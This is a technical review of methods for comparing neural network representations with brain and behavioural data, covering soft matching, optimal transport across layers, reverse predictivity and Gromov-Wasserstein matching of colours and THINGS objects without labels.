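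The map must also be strict enough to keep different areas apart. For each set of responses, let $a$ be its average dissimilarity to the same area in other animals and $b$ its average dissimilarity to all other areas. The silhouette score is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, and it approaches 1 when each area matches its counterpart in other animals but not other areas. If a strict method gives $a=0.7$ and $b=0.8$, the score is only 0.125, because even the same area in two animals comes out as dissimilar. If a looser method gives 0.2 and 0.5, the score is 0.6. The simulation showed roughly this pattern, with soft matching, which pairs individual units, scoring lower than zippering because it could not match the same layer well across two copies. The seven-layer network also scored lower than zippering, but because it could map one layer onto a different one too easily.

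The tests on real animals used recordings from six brain areas in 31 mice viewing 118 stimuli. Soft matching again predicted worst, linear regression did substantially better, and an approximate version of zippering did better still. For human fMRI responses to 1,000 photographs in seven visual areas, penalised linear regression predicted best, with zippering close behind. Thobani and colleagues suspect that fMRI is too coarse to show the effect of the activation function.

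This is the best available defence of a flexible map, because it relies on a measurement instead of a researcher's taste. The measurement is still rough. Thobani and colleagues tested only a few familiar methods, and they acknowledge that differences between random seeds may not resemble differences between real animals. A complicated map also cannot be fitted reliably with 118 stimuli, so a simple map may do best among mice only because the experiment was too small to support a more complicated one.

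### What a flexible map can fit

Testing on held-out images shows whether a regression has only memorised its training images, but a network can pass that test without learning anything like what the brain has learned.

In *Modeling Visual Cortex by Maximizing Layer-wise Multiscale Manifold Capacity*, Yerxa, Chung and Simoncelli (2026) predicted the responses of 102 neurons in the early visual area V1, recorded while macaques viewed 450 images of textures and matched noise. Their standard regression compressed the model's units into 25 components. With this method, an AlexNet trained to recognise objects predicted the responses only modestly better than an AlexNet with random weights, and hand-designed filters tuned to orientation and spatial frequency did substantially better than both.

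They then limited how many units the regression could use. For each neuron, the lasso picked the $k$ most useful model units, with $k$ ranging from 5 to 1,000, and a second regression fitted weights to those units alone. When the regression could use only a few units, trained networks did much better than the untrained one. In V1, the untrained network narrowed the gap to the object-recognition network only when the regression could use hundreds of units per neuron.

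The untrained network's success is real, since it holds for images that the regression has never seen. Random filters still respond to edges and contrast, and a weighted sum of enough of them can approximate many functions of an image, including those that V1 neurons compute. A high score can therefore come from the network's architecture and the number of predictors, without training. Yerxa and colleagues also note that two models can make identical predictions when one holds the relevant information in a single unit and the other spreads it over all of its units, a difference that appears in a plot of the score against $k$.

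But a good match need not always involve few units. When Thobani and colleagues mapped voxels between different people's brains with sparse regressions, which use few predictors, the predictions got worse. A voxel pools so many neurons that there is little reason to expect a handful of voxels in one brain to reproduce a voxel in another.

Predicting responses to held-out images from the same collection is also a fairly easy test. Models that appeared to predict brain activity equally well differed when researchers used them to synthesise images to control neural firing precisely, according to the Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026).

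### Predicting the network from the brain

Even a perfect prediction of brain activity would leave part of the network unexamined. If 100 of a layer's 1,000 units behave like IT neurons and the other 900 do something no brain does, a regression can give the 900 a weight of zero, and the layer will score as well as it would without them.

In *Reverse Predictivity*, Muzellec and Kar (2025) used neurons in macaque IT to predict each of a model's units. They call this reverse predictivity, and they call the usual method, which predicts neurons from model units, forward predictivity. In the forward direction, good models explained about 50 per cent of the variance in neural responses, but these models often contained many units that the neurons could not predict. Between two monkeys, prediction worked equally well in both directions.

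The images were 1,320 natural or naturalistic pictures of ten kinds of object, such as bears, chairs and planes, and 300 outlines, drawings and other stylised pictures of the same objects (York University, *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence*, 2026). *Beyond One-Way Mapping*, a related conference abstract by Muzellec and Kar (2025), reports recordings from 288 sites in two macaques. It compares the model units in the top and bottom tenths for explained variance. Those in the top tenth, which match the brain better, predicted more accurately how well people and macaques told objects apart. This makes the asymmetry harder to dismiss as a technical nuisance.

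In *Platonic Representations in visual cortex* (2026), the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault interprets the asymmetry as a sign that networks represent more dimensions than brains do. Mineault suggests that networks, being less constrained, pick up many brittle features that do not help them generalise, and cites as support Muzellec and Kar's finding that reverse predictivity is higher in adversarially trained networks, which learn to resist small image changes designed to mislead them. The extra dimensions would also be hard to detect by comparing distances, because each carries little variance and so barely changes the distances between items. A network and a brain could have a high RSA or CKA score and still differ in hundreds of these dimensions.

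Part of the asymmetry may nonetheless come from the recordings. The forward regression can draw on every unit in a layer, while the reverse one has only the few hundred sites that the electrodes reached. Thobani and colleagues list this kind of subsampling as a possible problem for brain-to-model maps. The monkey-to-monkey result partly answers this concern because the problem goes away when the targets are another monkey's neurons, as Kar says in York University's account. Symmetry alone would not answer it, since two monkeys recorded in the same way would look symmetric however poor the sampling. If a few hundred sites can predict another monkey's neurons well but cannot predict many of the model's units, sparse sampling cannot be the whole explanation, unless the electrodes missed exactly the neurons that resemble the unpredictable units.

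In August 2026, Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski tried to reduce the asymmetry by changing how a network learns (*Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*). They controlled how the variance of a layer's activity spreads over its principal components, the directions of greatest variation in decreasing order. If the share of variance along component $i$ falls roughly as $i^{-\alpha}$, a larger $\alpha$ concentrates the variance in the first few components. They trained an image network without labels and added a penalty whenever a layer's $\alpha$ differed from a target. They used recordings of 168 IT sites responding to 3,200 images only for testing.

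In the networks with the largest $\alpha$, reverse predictivity rose from 12 to 29 per cent. To combine the directions, Kostousov and colleagues used the harmonic mean of forward predictivity $F$ and reverse predictivity $R$, a measure that Muzellec and Kar had introduced:

$$\mathrm{BPI} = \frac{2FR}{F+R}$$

The combined score rose from about 20 to 31 per cent, but forward predictivity ($F$) seems to have fallen by roughly half, a larger loss than the modest one Kostousov and colleagues describe. With $R=12$, a combined score of 20 requires $F$ to be about 60, and with $R=29$, a score of 31 requires $F$ to be about 33. This estimate is approximate because the published figures are rounded and summarise several networks.

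Reverse predictivity could have improved without the network becoming more brain-like, because the penalty reduced the layer's effective dimensionality and so left less to predict. If a network discards most of its dimensions, what remains is easier to predict from a small sample of neurons, whether or not the brain shares the remaining dimensions. Forward predictivity should fall if some of the discarded dimensions had been useful for predicting neurons. The experiment does show that the asymmetry depends on how the network learned and can be changed without training on any neural data.

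### Whether the axes are shared

All the regressions above can mix the model's units freely. Researchers who care about single units object to this because what an individual neuron responds to is a discovery about the brain. If a V1 neuron responds to vertical edges, a method that treats the neuron as interchangeable with an arbitrary mixture of its neighbours loses that discovery.

Attempts to pair units between artificial networks go back at least to *Convergent Learning* (2015), which compared two ways of matching the units of separately trained networks. One gave each unit a partner of its own, and the other paired each unit with its most correlated counterpart, even if other units shared that counterpart. For many units, both methods gave the same partner. The average correlation under one-to-one pairing was highest in the first and fifth convolutional layers and lower in between. Where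 the results differed, the one-to-one partner was often much less correlated, perhaps because the networks represented the same features with different numbers of units.

Neither method handles a network and a brain well. One-to-one pairing needs equal numbers of units, and free choice makes any very wide layer look similar to everything, because a wide layer is likely to contain a good partner for any unit. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, solve both problems by treating the comparison as optimal transport, the problem of moving goods from senders to receivers as cheaply as possible. Let $u_a$ be the list of responses of unit $a$ in $X$ to all the items, and $v_b$ the same for unit $b$ in $Y$. The $p$ units of $X$ each send out $1/p$ of the goods, the $q$ units of $Y$ each receive $1/q$, and $P_{ab}$ is the amount that goes from $a$ to $b$. The soft matching distance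 is

$$d(X,Y) = \sqrt{\min_{P} \sum_{a,b} P_{ab}\,\lVert u_a - v_b \rVert^2}, \qquad P_{ab} \ge 0,\quad \sum_b P_{ab} = \frac1p,\quad \sum_a P_{ab} = \frac1q$$

When the systems have equally many units, the optimal plan is a one-to-one pairing. Otherwise, some units must divide their weight among several partners. If we centre each unit's responses and scale them to the same length, the optimal plan also maximises $\sum_{a,b} P_{ab}\,\mathrm{corr}(u_a, v_b)$, the average correlation between matched units, which is easier to interpret than the distance. The distance is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality.

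The example of the cup, face and house shows what the constraints do. Let $X$ have one face unit and one house unit, and let $Y$ have two face units and one house unit, all tuned as before. Each unit of $X$ sends out a weight of one half, and each unit of $Y$ can take in one third. The face unit of $X$ sends all its weight to the face units of $Y$. The house unit sends one third to its counterpart, which is then full, and the remaining sixth has to go to a face unit, with which its correlation is −0.5. The score is $\tfrac56 \times 1 + \tfrac16 \times (-0.5) = 0.75$. If units could choose their partners freely, the score would be 1, as it would be with a linear fit. Soft matching is therefore sensitive to how many units each system devotes to each feature.

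Khosla and Williams used this measure to test whether trained networks share their axes, meaning the directions in the space of activity that correspond to single units. Rotating one network should worsen the match if the axes are shared, but make no difference if they are arbitrary. They drew a random rotation $Q$ and applied it gradually by taking fractional powers $Q^\alpha$, from no rotation at $\alpha = 0$ to the full rotation at $\alpha = 1$. (This $\alpha$ is unrelated to the one that describes variance.) At each step they computed the soft matching score between $XQ^\alpha$ and $Y$.

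The match was best with the original axes and fell steadily as the rotation increased. This held for early and late layers, for two copies of the image network ResNet20 with different starting weights, for ResNet20 compared with VGG16, which has a different architecture, and for networks trained on different image collections. The axes were far from identical, but they agreed more than expected by chance.

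RSA with Euclidean distances, CKA and Procrustes alignment give exactly the same score at every step of this test, so they cannot distinguish networks that share axes, as these do, from networks whose axes were scrambled by training. The case for geometry assumes that units are arbitrary coordinates, and the shared axes show that this assumption is false for these networks.

Khosla and Williams suggest that the activation function is responsible. Networks apply a nonlinear function to each unit separately before passing the responses to the next layer. This weakens the standard argument for ignoring rotations, which is that the next layer can undo them. The most common activation function, a rectifier, sets negative values to zero. In the rotated version of the toy system, it would move the house from (−2.83, 2.83) to (0, 2.83) and shrink its distance from the face from 5 to 2.24. It would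 change nothing in the original version, where no response was negative, so the two versions would have different geometries after the rectifier even though they had the same geometry before it.

It is less clear how much the axes matter. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) tested whether the later layers of a network could learn to invert a random rotation of an earlier one, and concluded that although the axes matter, no unique set of them is necessary for the same accuracy. This suggests that training tends to produce shared axes, but that a network could do without them. *Contravariance Theory* argues instead that the constraints of a hard task force particular axes to emerge, so that performing well enough would guarantee a match of single units and the choice of measure would hardly matter. The measures that researchers now use disagree with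 one another too often for this to describe current comparisons, even if it is right in the limit.

*Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) repeated the rotation test on language models, comparing them with each other and with fMRI responses from the human language network, the brain regions that process language. In essentially every comparison, the original axes matched better than randomly rotated ones but worse than the best possible rotation. The effect in the brain comparison is a little surprising, since the borders of voxels are arbitrary. It arises perhaps because neighbouring neurons tend to have similar tuning, so a voxel preserves some of it.

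Khosla and Williams also argue that soft matching separates candidate models of the brain that linear predictivity ranks alike. But Thobani and colleagues found that regression also separates such models when it is run in both directions.

### Coupling layers as well as units

Soft matching compares one layer with another, so a researcher comparing whole networks still has to choose which layers to pair. The usual method matches each layer to whichever layer of the other network fits it best. Several layers can then be matched to the same layer while others are left unmatched, and the result depends on which network the researcher starts from.

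Shah and Khosla (2025), in *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport*, apply the transport idea twice. First they find the best soft matching of units for every pair of layers and record its cost $C_{\ell m}$. Then they find the plan $R$ that couples the layers of the two networks most cheaply overall:

$$\min_R \sum_{\ell,m} R_{\ell m} C_{\ell m}, \qquad R_{\ell m} \ge 0,\quad \sum_m R_{\ell m} = \frac1L,\quad \sum_\ell R_{\ell m} = \frac1M$$

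where $L$ and $M$ are the numbers of layers. Every layer has to take part equally, but a layer in a shallow network can spread its share over several layers in a deeper one. To score the result, they reconstruct each unit's responses to held-out items from its partners and average the correlations with the real responses.

For language models, they averaged the activations over each of 2,552 sentences. For brains, they treated seven visual regions as layers and voxels as units, using data from four people who had seen the same 1,000 photographs. The table gives the highest and lowest scores for the joint coupling in each group, alongside two alternatives. One keeps the unit matching but shuffles the pairing of layers, and the other chooses the best match for each layer separately.

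| Pair | Joint coupling | Layers shuffled | Best partner for each layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B and Llama-3.2 3B | 0.558 | 0.510 | 0.505 |
| Llama-3.2 3B and Qwen-2.5 3B | 0.383 | 0.374 | 0.346 |
| Person A and person B | 0.244 | 0.135 | 0.245 |
| Person C and person D | 0.197 | 0.112 | 0.199 |

The joint coupling scored highest for all six pairs of language models. It also matched early layers with early and late with late, although the method does not favor keeping layers in order. But shuffling the layers lowered the score very little, and in four of the six pairs the shuffled version scored higher than choosing the best partner for each layer. Most of the score in language models therefore comes from matching units, and pairing the layers correctly adds a few hundredths at most.

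In the brain, the pairing of regions matters much more, since shuffling it nearly halves the scores. The joint coupling is no more accurate than separate choices, but it maps each region in one person to the same region in the other, which the separate choices failed to do. This result is partly built in, because with seven regions on each side the optimal plan has to be one-to-one. However, there are 5,040 one-to-one plans, and the method had no information about which regions correspond.

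Vision transformers, a newer type of image network, fit the single-unit view badly. Khosla and others had earlier found no preferred axes in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer of a transformer adds its output. Shah and Khosla compared ten pairs of these networks using 20,000 photographs. Without rotation, the joint coupling beat the separate choice of layers in only five of the ten pairs, and its scores ranged from 0.149 to 0.588. When they let the method rotate each layer before matching its units, the scores rose to between 0.580 and 0.850, and the orderly match between layers appeared consistently. The networks therefore had much in common that could not be found by pairing their original units.

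Adding a rotation lowered one pair's score from 0.624 to 0.283 when each layer chose its partner separately. A rotation can always leave a layer unchanged, so adding one should not lower the score if the fit finds the best solution and carries over to new images. The separate choices may have overfitted or settled on poor solutions, which could explain some of the joint coupling's lead over them. Searching over rotations took too much computation for the language models and the brain data, so nobody knows how much it would have raised those scores. Even without rotations, the amount of computation grows slightly faster than the cube of the number of units in a layer.

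Thobani and colleagues propose a compromise that would suit both kinds of network. Like zippering, it would undo and reapply the activation function, but it would let units mix only within limited groups, so that the map preserves shared axes where they exist. They expect it to describe the differences between animals better than free mixing or soft matching, but they have not yet estimated it from data.

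## Matching model items to human judgements without labels

Fitting a map between units requires knowing in advance which responses belong to the same photograph. The strong claim is that relational geometry makes this knowledge unnecessary. To test this, researchers remove the labels from a model's distances among a set of items and from people's judgements of how similar the same items are. They then search for the pairing of items that makes the two sets of distances agree best, and use the labels only to count how many items they paired correctly.

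Similarity judgements suit this test because psychologists have collected them for very large sets of items. A successful match links a model to the way people sort things, but not to any particular part of the brain.

### How the search works

Gromov-Wasserstein matching is the most common method. Let $D$ be the table of human dissimilarities among $n$ items and $D'$ the model's table, with its rows in an unknown order. The unknown is a transport plan $\Gamma$, a table like the one in soft matching except that it pairs items instead of units. The entry $\Gamma_{ik}$ is the amount of human item $i$ that the plan assigns to model item $k$. The best plan is the one that minimises

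$$\sum_{i,j,k,l}\left(D_{ij}-D'_{kl}\right)^2\Gamma_{ik}\Gamma_{jl}, \qquad \Gamma_{ik}\ge 0,\quad \sum_k\Gamma_{ik}=\frac1n,\quad \sum_i\Gamma_{ik}=\frac1n$$

If the plan matches $i$ to $k$ and $j$ to $l$, the objective penalizes the squared difference between the distance from $i$ to $j$ and the distance from $k$ to $l$. The objective is zero only if some pairing preserves every distance.

A three-item example shows when this works. Suppose people place A and B at distance 2, A and C at distance 3, and B and C at distance 4, and the model has the same distances. There are six one-to-one pairings. If the plan wrongly swaps B and C, it compares the 2 with a 3 and the 3 with a 2. Each squared difference is 1 and counts twice because the sum includes both orders of each pair of items. Every term has a weight of $\tfrac13\times\tfrac13$, so the weighted sum is $\tfrac49$, or 0.44. The table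 gives this sum for all six pairings, for this triangle and for two triangles that are more regular.

| Pairing | Sides 2, 3, 4 | Sides 3, 3, 4 | Sides 3, 3, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B and C swapped | 0.44 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B swapped | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0 |
| A and C swapped | 1.78 | 0.44 | 0 |
| A to B, B to C, C to A | 1.33 | 0.44 | 0 |
| A to C, C to B, B to A | 1.33 | 0.44 | 0 |

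With three different sides, only the correct pairing costs nothing. Two equal sides leave two perfect pairings, and three equal sides leave all six.

Noise can also give a wrong pairing the smallest mismatch. If the model's distances in the first triangle were 3.1, 2.9 and 4 instead of 2, 3 and 4, the correct pairing would have a mismatch of 0.27, while swapping B and C would lower it to 0.18. Even a search that always finds the smallest mismatch would then return the wrong pairing.

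The lowest-cost plan is hard to find, even when it is the correct one. The plan appears twice in each term of the cost, so the problem has many local minima, which are plans that no small change improves. No known method finds the best plan efficiently in general. Most researchers therefore subtract $\varepsilon H(\Gamma)$ from the cost, where $H(\Gamma)=-\sum_{i,k}\Gamma_{ik}\log\Gamma_{ik}$ is the plan's entropy. Entropy is high when a plan spreads each item over many partners, so subtracting it smooths the problem and speeds up the computation. But if $\varepsilon$ is too large, the entropy term outweighs the distances. In the 2, 3, 4 triangle, a plan that spreads every item evenly over all three partners has a cost of 4.89, yet it scores better than the correct pairing once $\varepsilon$ exceeds about 4.45. Researchers usually try many small values of $\varepsilon$, each from a different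 random starting plan, and keep the result with the lowest cost before the entropy term is subtracted.

The local minima are often plausible mismatches. Houry, Feydy and Vialard (2026), in *Gromov-Wasserstein at Scale, Beyond Squared Norms*, matched points on two three-dimensional figures, one with its arms raised and the other running. From 500 random starts they reached 25 distinct local minima, which corresponded to swaps of body parts, mainly left for right. More starts led to the correct match than to any other, but a single start could easily have matched the wrong limbs.

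A failed match can therefore result from the search method. In *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025) matched ten classes of image to ten class names using only the distances within a vision model and within a language model. With ten items, a computer can check every possible pairing, so the optimum is known. The entropy method never found it and matched 33.5 per cent of the classes correctly on average. Two slower solvers found it every time and matched all ten correctly. Schnaus and colleagues' own solver could prove that it had found the best pairing for up to 40 classes. But its running time grows with the fifth power of the number of items, so going from 40 items to 1,854, the size of the largest human comparison described below, would multiply the running time by roughly 200 million.

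### Concepts in text, images and sound

Children learn the names of many objects without anyone pointing and naming. One line of work on aligning conceptual systems began when Roads and Love (2019), in *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems*, asked whether a child could in principle learn these names by noticing that words relate to one another much as the objects do. They built one system of concepts from words that occur together in text, a second from labelled objects that appear together in photographs, and a third from labelled sounds that occur together in short recordings.

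Roads and Love generated up to 10,000 pairings at each level of accuracy, from almost all wrong to almost all right, instead of searching for the best one. They scored each pairing with the correlation that RSA uses to test whether more accurate pairings score higher, since a search could then use the score to move towards the correct pairing. Between text and images, accuracy and score correlated at 0.99, but this correlation depended heavily on the number of concepts, rising from 0.16 with 10 concepts to 0.67 with 30, 0.96 with 100 and 0.98 with 300.

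The score also fell further for worse mistakes. Swapping two concepts from the same group, such as two fruits, lowered it by 0.16 per cent on average, while a swap between groups, such as a pear for a violin, lowered it by 1.31 per cent. This helps a learner who only needs to be roughly right. It also means the evidence separating a pear from an apple is about eight times weaker than that separating a pear from a violin, so noise can overturn it more easily.

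Roads and Love call a wrong pairing a misleading mapping if it outscores the correct one. Their measure of alignment strength is 1 if no such mappings exist and 0 if every wrong pairing is misleading. For random sets of 10 concepts, it was 0.50 with two systems and 0.61 with all three. For 59 concepts, it was about 0.95 in both cases. The 10 concepts that children learn earliest scored 0.65, compared with 0.53 for random ones.

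Any strength below 1, even 0.95, means that at least one wrong mapping scores higher than the right one, so a thorough search for the highest score would end on a wrong mapping. A sample of 10,000 can also miss such mappings, because 59 concepts have more than $10^{80}$ possible mappings, whereas a search would specifically favour the highest-scoring ones. The experiment shows that shared geometry carries a strong signal about which concepts correspond, but not that the whole correspondence can be recovered from it. Roads and Love left the search for later work.

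A few known pairs make the task much easier. In *Signatures of cross-modal alignment in children's early concepts*, Aho, Roads and Love (2023) simulated learners who already knew the names of some objects. Each learner was given two new objects and two new words, and chose the pairing that best preserved their relations to the known concepts. With only a handful of known concepts, the learners were right more than 80 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This may well be closer to a child's situation, but it tests a weaker claim than matching without any labels would, because the known pairs fix how the two systems line up.

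### Ninety-three colours

Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2023), in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences*, ran the full search between human judgements and two OpenAI language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models are long out of date, but the study is still one of the clearest illustrations of how much a matching rate can differ from a correlation.

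The human data came from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with red-green colour blindness, who rated pairs of colours from 0 to 7 for how different they looked. The language models rated the same 93 colours in text, with each colour given as a HEX code, which specifies its amounts of red, green and blue. Kawakita and colleagues also calculated distances between the colours in two standard colour spaces, RGB and LAB. For each comparison, they ran the search 500 times and kept the plan with the smallest mismatch between the two sets of colour differences. The table compares each system with the people who had typical colour vision. Random matching would get an average of 1 colour in 93 right, or 1.1 per cent.

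| System | RSA | Colours matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| LAB colour space | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB colour space | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| People with red-green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7.5% |

GPT-4's correlation was only slightly higher than LAB's, but GPT-4 matched 85 colours correctly and LAB matched 4. Kawakita and colleagues conclude that a correlation can be high even when individual items do not correspond. They add that GPT-4 was not simply computing RGB or LAB distances from the codes, since neither space produced a comparable match.

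The GPT-4 result is strong evidence that two sets of judgements can share enough geometry to identify individual items. It covers only judgements, because Kawakita and colleagues had no access to GPT-4's internal activations. GPT-4 had also learned from a great deal of human writing, and Kawakita and colleagues note that the model and the participants probably shared an English-language background. A version of GPT-4 that was given patches of colour instead of codes matched the human judgements slightly less well.

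The low scores are harder to interpret. If the circle of twelve hues described earlier were turned by one step, every hue would have the wrong partner and the matching rate would be zero. GPT-3.5's wrong matches were mostly between similar colours, so its 11.8 per cent understates how much it had in common with people. With LAB, similar colours ended up far apart, which could mean that the search had turned or flipped the colour wheel, or had found no sensible arrangement. The matching rate alone does not distinguish these cases.

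### 1,854 objects

Colours vary along only a few dimensions. In *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences*, Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) tried the same method on a much more varied set, the 1,854 objects in the THINGS collection. The human data were 4.7 million judgements in which a person saw three objects and picked the odd one out. Takahashi and colleagues fitted coordinates to the objects so that people's choices rarely separated objects with similar coordinates, then calculated dissimilarities from those coordinates. For the models, they used the distances between objects in each network's last layer before the output.

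The 27 networks fell into five groups. Six were supervised, meaning they had learned to name the object in an image. Five were self-supervised and had learned from images without labels, and another five had started that way and were then trained with labels. Eight were trained with CLIP to match images with their captions. The last three had random weights and served as a baseline.

RSA barely separated the trained groups. The supervised networks and most of the self-supervised ones correlated with human judgements at about 0.4, those with both kinds of training at about 0.45, and the CLIP networks at about 0.5. The exceptions were two networks based on masked autoencoding, in which a network learns to fill in hidden parts of an image. They reached about 0.1 without labels and 0.25 with them.

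The groups differed much more without the labels. The table shows the share of objects matched correctly, first for the plan with the lowest objective value and then for whichever of the 500 plans matched the most objects correctly.

| Training | Lowest-cost plan | Best-matching plan |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | About 20% for three networks | About 10% or more for most |
| Supervised | About 10% for some | About 10% for most |
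| Self-supervised, then labels | About 10% for some | About 10% for most |
| Self-supervised only | Chance | At most 1.5% |

Random pairing would match one object in 1,854, or 0.05 per cent. In the strongest example that Takahashi and colleagues describe, a CLIP network matched 26.2 per cent, or about 486 objects, and its wrong matches tended to be between objects of a similar kind. SimCLR, a self-supervised network with a typical RSA score for its group, matched none.

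These results partly support the strong claim. The best network correctly matched 486 of 1,854 objects, too many to be luck, so the geometry alone does identify many individual objects. But that network still missed about three quarters of them, and most networks in the study matched far fewer despite having similar RSA scores.

Takahashi and colleagues conclude that linguistic information, in which they include class labels as well as captions, makes fine-grained matching possible. The best evidence comes from two SimCLR networks whose matching accuracy rose from chance to about 10 per cent after labelled training, with the same architecture and the same images. The comparison with CLIP is less controlled, because the CLIP networks also learned from different and often much larger collections of images. Takahashi and colleagues also point out that the odd-one-out task encourages people to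 judge by meaning instead of appearance, which could make networks trained only on images look less human than they would in a more visual task.

### Why the cheapest plan was often wrong

For most of the networks trained with labels or captions, the lowest-cost plan matched items no better than chance, but another of the 500 plans matched about 10 per cent of them. So the search found a much better pairing for these networks, but that pairing had a higher cost than a worse one.

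This could happen in two ways. The correct pairing might have the lowest cost, while the search found only poor local minima, among which a lower cost did not reliably mean a more accurate pairing. Or the human and model distances might differ so much that some wrong pairing has a lower cost than the correct one, as in the noisy triangle. Anyone who has the labels can tell these cases apart by calculating the cost of the correct pairing. If it is lower than anything the search found, the search failed. If it is higher, even a perfect search would return a wrong pairing.

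Takahashi and colleagues defend reporting the best-matching plan because the matching rate fluctuates between plans, so a single lowest-cost plan may be unrepresentative. This choice is reasonable for describing the geometry, but it weakens the result as a test of the strong claim, because identifying the best-matching of the 500 plans requires already knowing the correct matches.

Choosing the best of 500 plans also raises the score expected by chance. To allow for this, Takahashi and colleagues generated 500 random plans, recorded the highest matching rate among them, and repeated this 1,000 times. A random one-to-one pairing matches one object correctly on average, whatever the number of objects, and the best of 500 typically matches about five, or 0.3 per cent. The 10 per cent rates are far above that level. The best self-supervised network matched 27 objects, or 1.46 per cent, which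 is also above it, although Takahashi and colleagues describe the self-supervised networks as a group as at chance.

Those 27 matches may not mean much, because random plans are too easy a baseline. A plan that matches most animals to animals and most tools to tools will match more individual objects correctly by chance than a plan that ignores categories. A network's matching rate should exceed that of random pairing within the correct categories before it counts as evidence that the network shares fine structure with people.

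Categories account for part of the agreement. Takahashi and colleagues sorted 1,283 of the objects into 20 categories, such as animals, vehicles and furniture, and counted a match as correct if it fell in the right category. Chance was about 15 per cent. The three best CLIP networks reached around 50 per cent with their lowest-cost plans. SimCLR and another self-supervised network stayed at chance with theirs, but reached about 25 per cent with the best of the 500 plans. In a separate cluster analysis, these networks grouped objects into human-like categories almost as well as supervised ones did. Distances between categories can produce a fair correlation without any agreement within them, which explains how these networks can correlate with human judgements at 0.4 and still match almost no individual objects.

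Matching images to captions shows a similar pattern. In *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026) aligned vision models with language models using unpaired images and captions. Random starting plans gave little signal, so they first grouped each side into 30 clusters, matched the clusters by their geometry, and refined the match from there. When they tested the result on images with known captions, an average of 15.4 per cent of the captions were closer to an image than its true caption, compared with 50 per cent for random matching. For a version of CLIP trained on 400 million matched pairs, the figure was 0.06 per cent. Geometry therefore put images in roughly the right region of the language model's space, but rarely next to the right caption. Success depended strongly on how similar the two geometries were, and standard scores such as CKA predicted it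 well.

### When there is only one answer

In November 2026, Syrota, Lopez I Serrano and colleagues proved under what conditions matching without pairs has a unique answer (*Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations*). Their theorem extends the point about triangles from a few items to a continuous range of possible data.

It rests on two main assumptions. The first is that the data lie close to a smooth, connected, bounded and possibly high-dimensional surface, with some data everywhere on it. The second is that each model assigns coordinates to this surface smoothly and never gives two data points the same representation. Distances are measured along the surface itself, so they depend on the data rather than the model and are the same for both models, even if only one of them stretches its internal space.

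Let $f_a$ be the function that turns a representation in model $a$ back into the data point it stands for, and let $f_b$ do the same for model $b$. The correct match is then

$$A=f_b^{-1}\circ f_a$$

which goes from a representation in $a$ to its data point, and from there to the representation in $b$. A symmetry $S$ is a way of moving the data points around that leaves every distance, and the density of data everywhere, unchanged. For any such $S$, the map $f_b^{-1}\circ S\circ f_a$ fits the unpaired data exactly as well as $A$. Syrota and colleagues show that every perfectly fitting map has this form. The correct match is therefore identifiable, meaning that it is the only map that fits, if and only if the data have no symmetry except leaving every point where it is.

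For example, if data are spread evenly over a sphere, any rotation fits. If they are concentrated around one point, rotations about that point still fit. With three unequal concentrations in general positions, only one alignment fits. Syrota and colleagues also prove that symmetric data are the exception, because an arbitrarily small change in density can break every symmetry, and data without symmetries stay that way under any small enough change. Under these conditions, the Gromov-Wasserstein cost has exactly one best solution.

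The studies of colours and objects also had the advantage that both sides contained the same items in a different order. In that case, Syrota and colleagues prove that the best solution is almost certain to be correct, even if the data are symmetric, as long as at least three items are drawn at random. A random sample almost never contains two equal distances, so it is like the triangle with sides 2, 3 and 4.

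That guarantee requires both systems to have the same distances, but people and networks do not. Their distances correlated at only 0.4 to 0.5 in the THINGS study. An experiment by Syrota and colleagues suggests how much such differences matter. They trained pairs of image models on handwritten digits and on pictures of clothing, with different assumptions built into the two models in each pair. When they measured distances along the data surface, the models' distances correlated above 0.97, and when both models had encoded the same images, the method ranked the true partner first for at least 99 per cent of test images. With straight-line distances between representations, the correlations fell to 0.71 and 0.61, and the success rates to 35 and 68 per cent. The theorem therefore shows that unpaired matching is possible in principle, but it does not guarantee that human judgements and network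 distances will identify the right pairing.

The search can also miss the best solution even when there is only one. On a simulated sphere with three unequal concentrations, where only one rotation was correct, Gromov-Wasserstein matching alone ended more than 90 degrees from it in four to eight runs out of ten. Syrota and colleagues did much better when they started from an easier problem, which compares each item's set of distances to all the others, ignoring which distance belongs to which item. In the 2, 3, 4 triangle, A has distances 2 and 3, B has 2 and 4, and C has 3 and 4, so these sets are enough to tell the three items apart.

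Photographs of faces were harder to match because a mirror image of a face is about as likely to occur as the original, and flipping every photograph leaves the distances between them unchanged. Gromov-Wasserstein matching alone failed in 10 of 35 attempts, and the better starting point reduced this to 7. In every failed attempt, the method matched faces to their mirror images. It ranked the mirror image first for 87 to 99 per cent of the test faces and the true partner first for at most 11 per cent. These attempts were therefore near-total failures by the usual matching rate, although the method had recovered almost everything except left-right orientation.

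## Matching brains without shared images

So far, unlabelled matches have used tables of similarity judgements as the human data. Brain recordings are a harder test because they are much noisier, and most researchers have started by matching one person's brain to another's. Two people's visual systems presumably resemble each other more than either resembles a network, so if geometry cannot match two brains, it is unlikely to match a brain to a network.

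### Hyperalignment depends on shared stimuli

The usual way to match two people's brain activity is to show both of them the same things. *Inter-individual and inter-site neural code conversion without shared stimuli* distinguishes pairwise methods, which convert one person's activity patterns into another's, from template methods, which map everyone into a common space. The best-known template method is hyperalignment, which James Haxby and colleagues introduced in 2011. According to *Hyperalignment*, a later account of the method, each person's own transformation into the common space preserves the dissimilarities between their activity patterns. Hyperalignment therefore works much like Procrustes alignment, and the shared stimuli determine which rows of two people's tables correspond.

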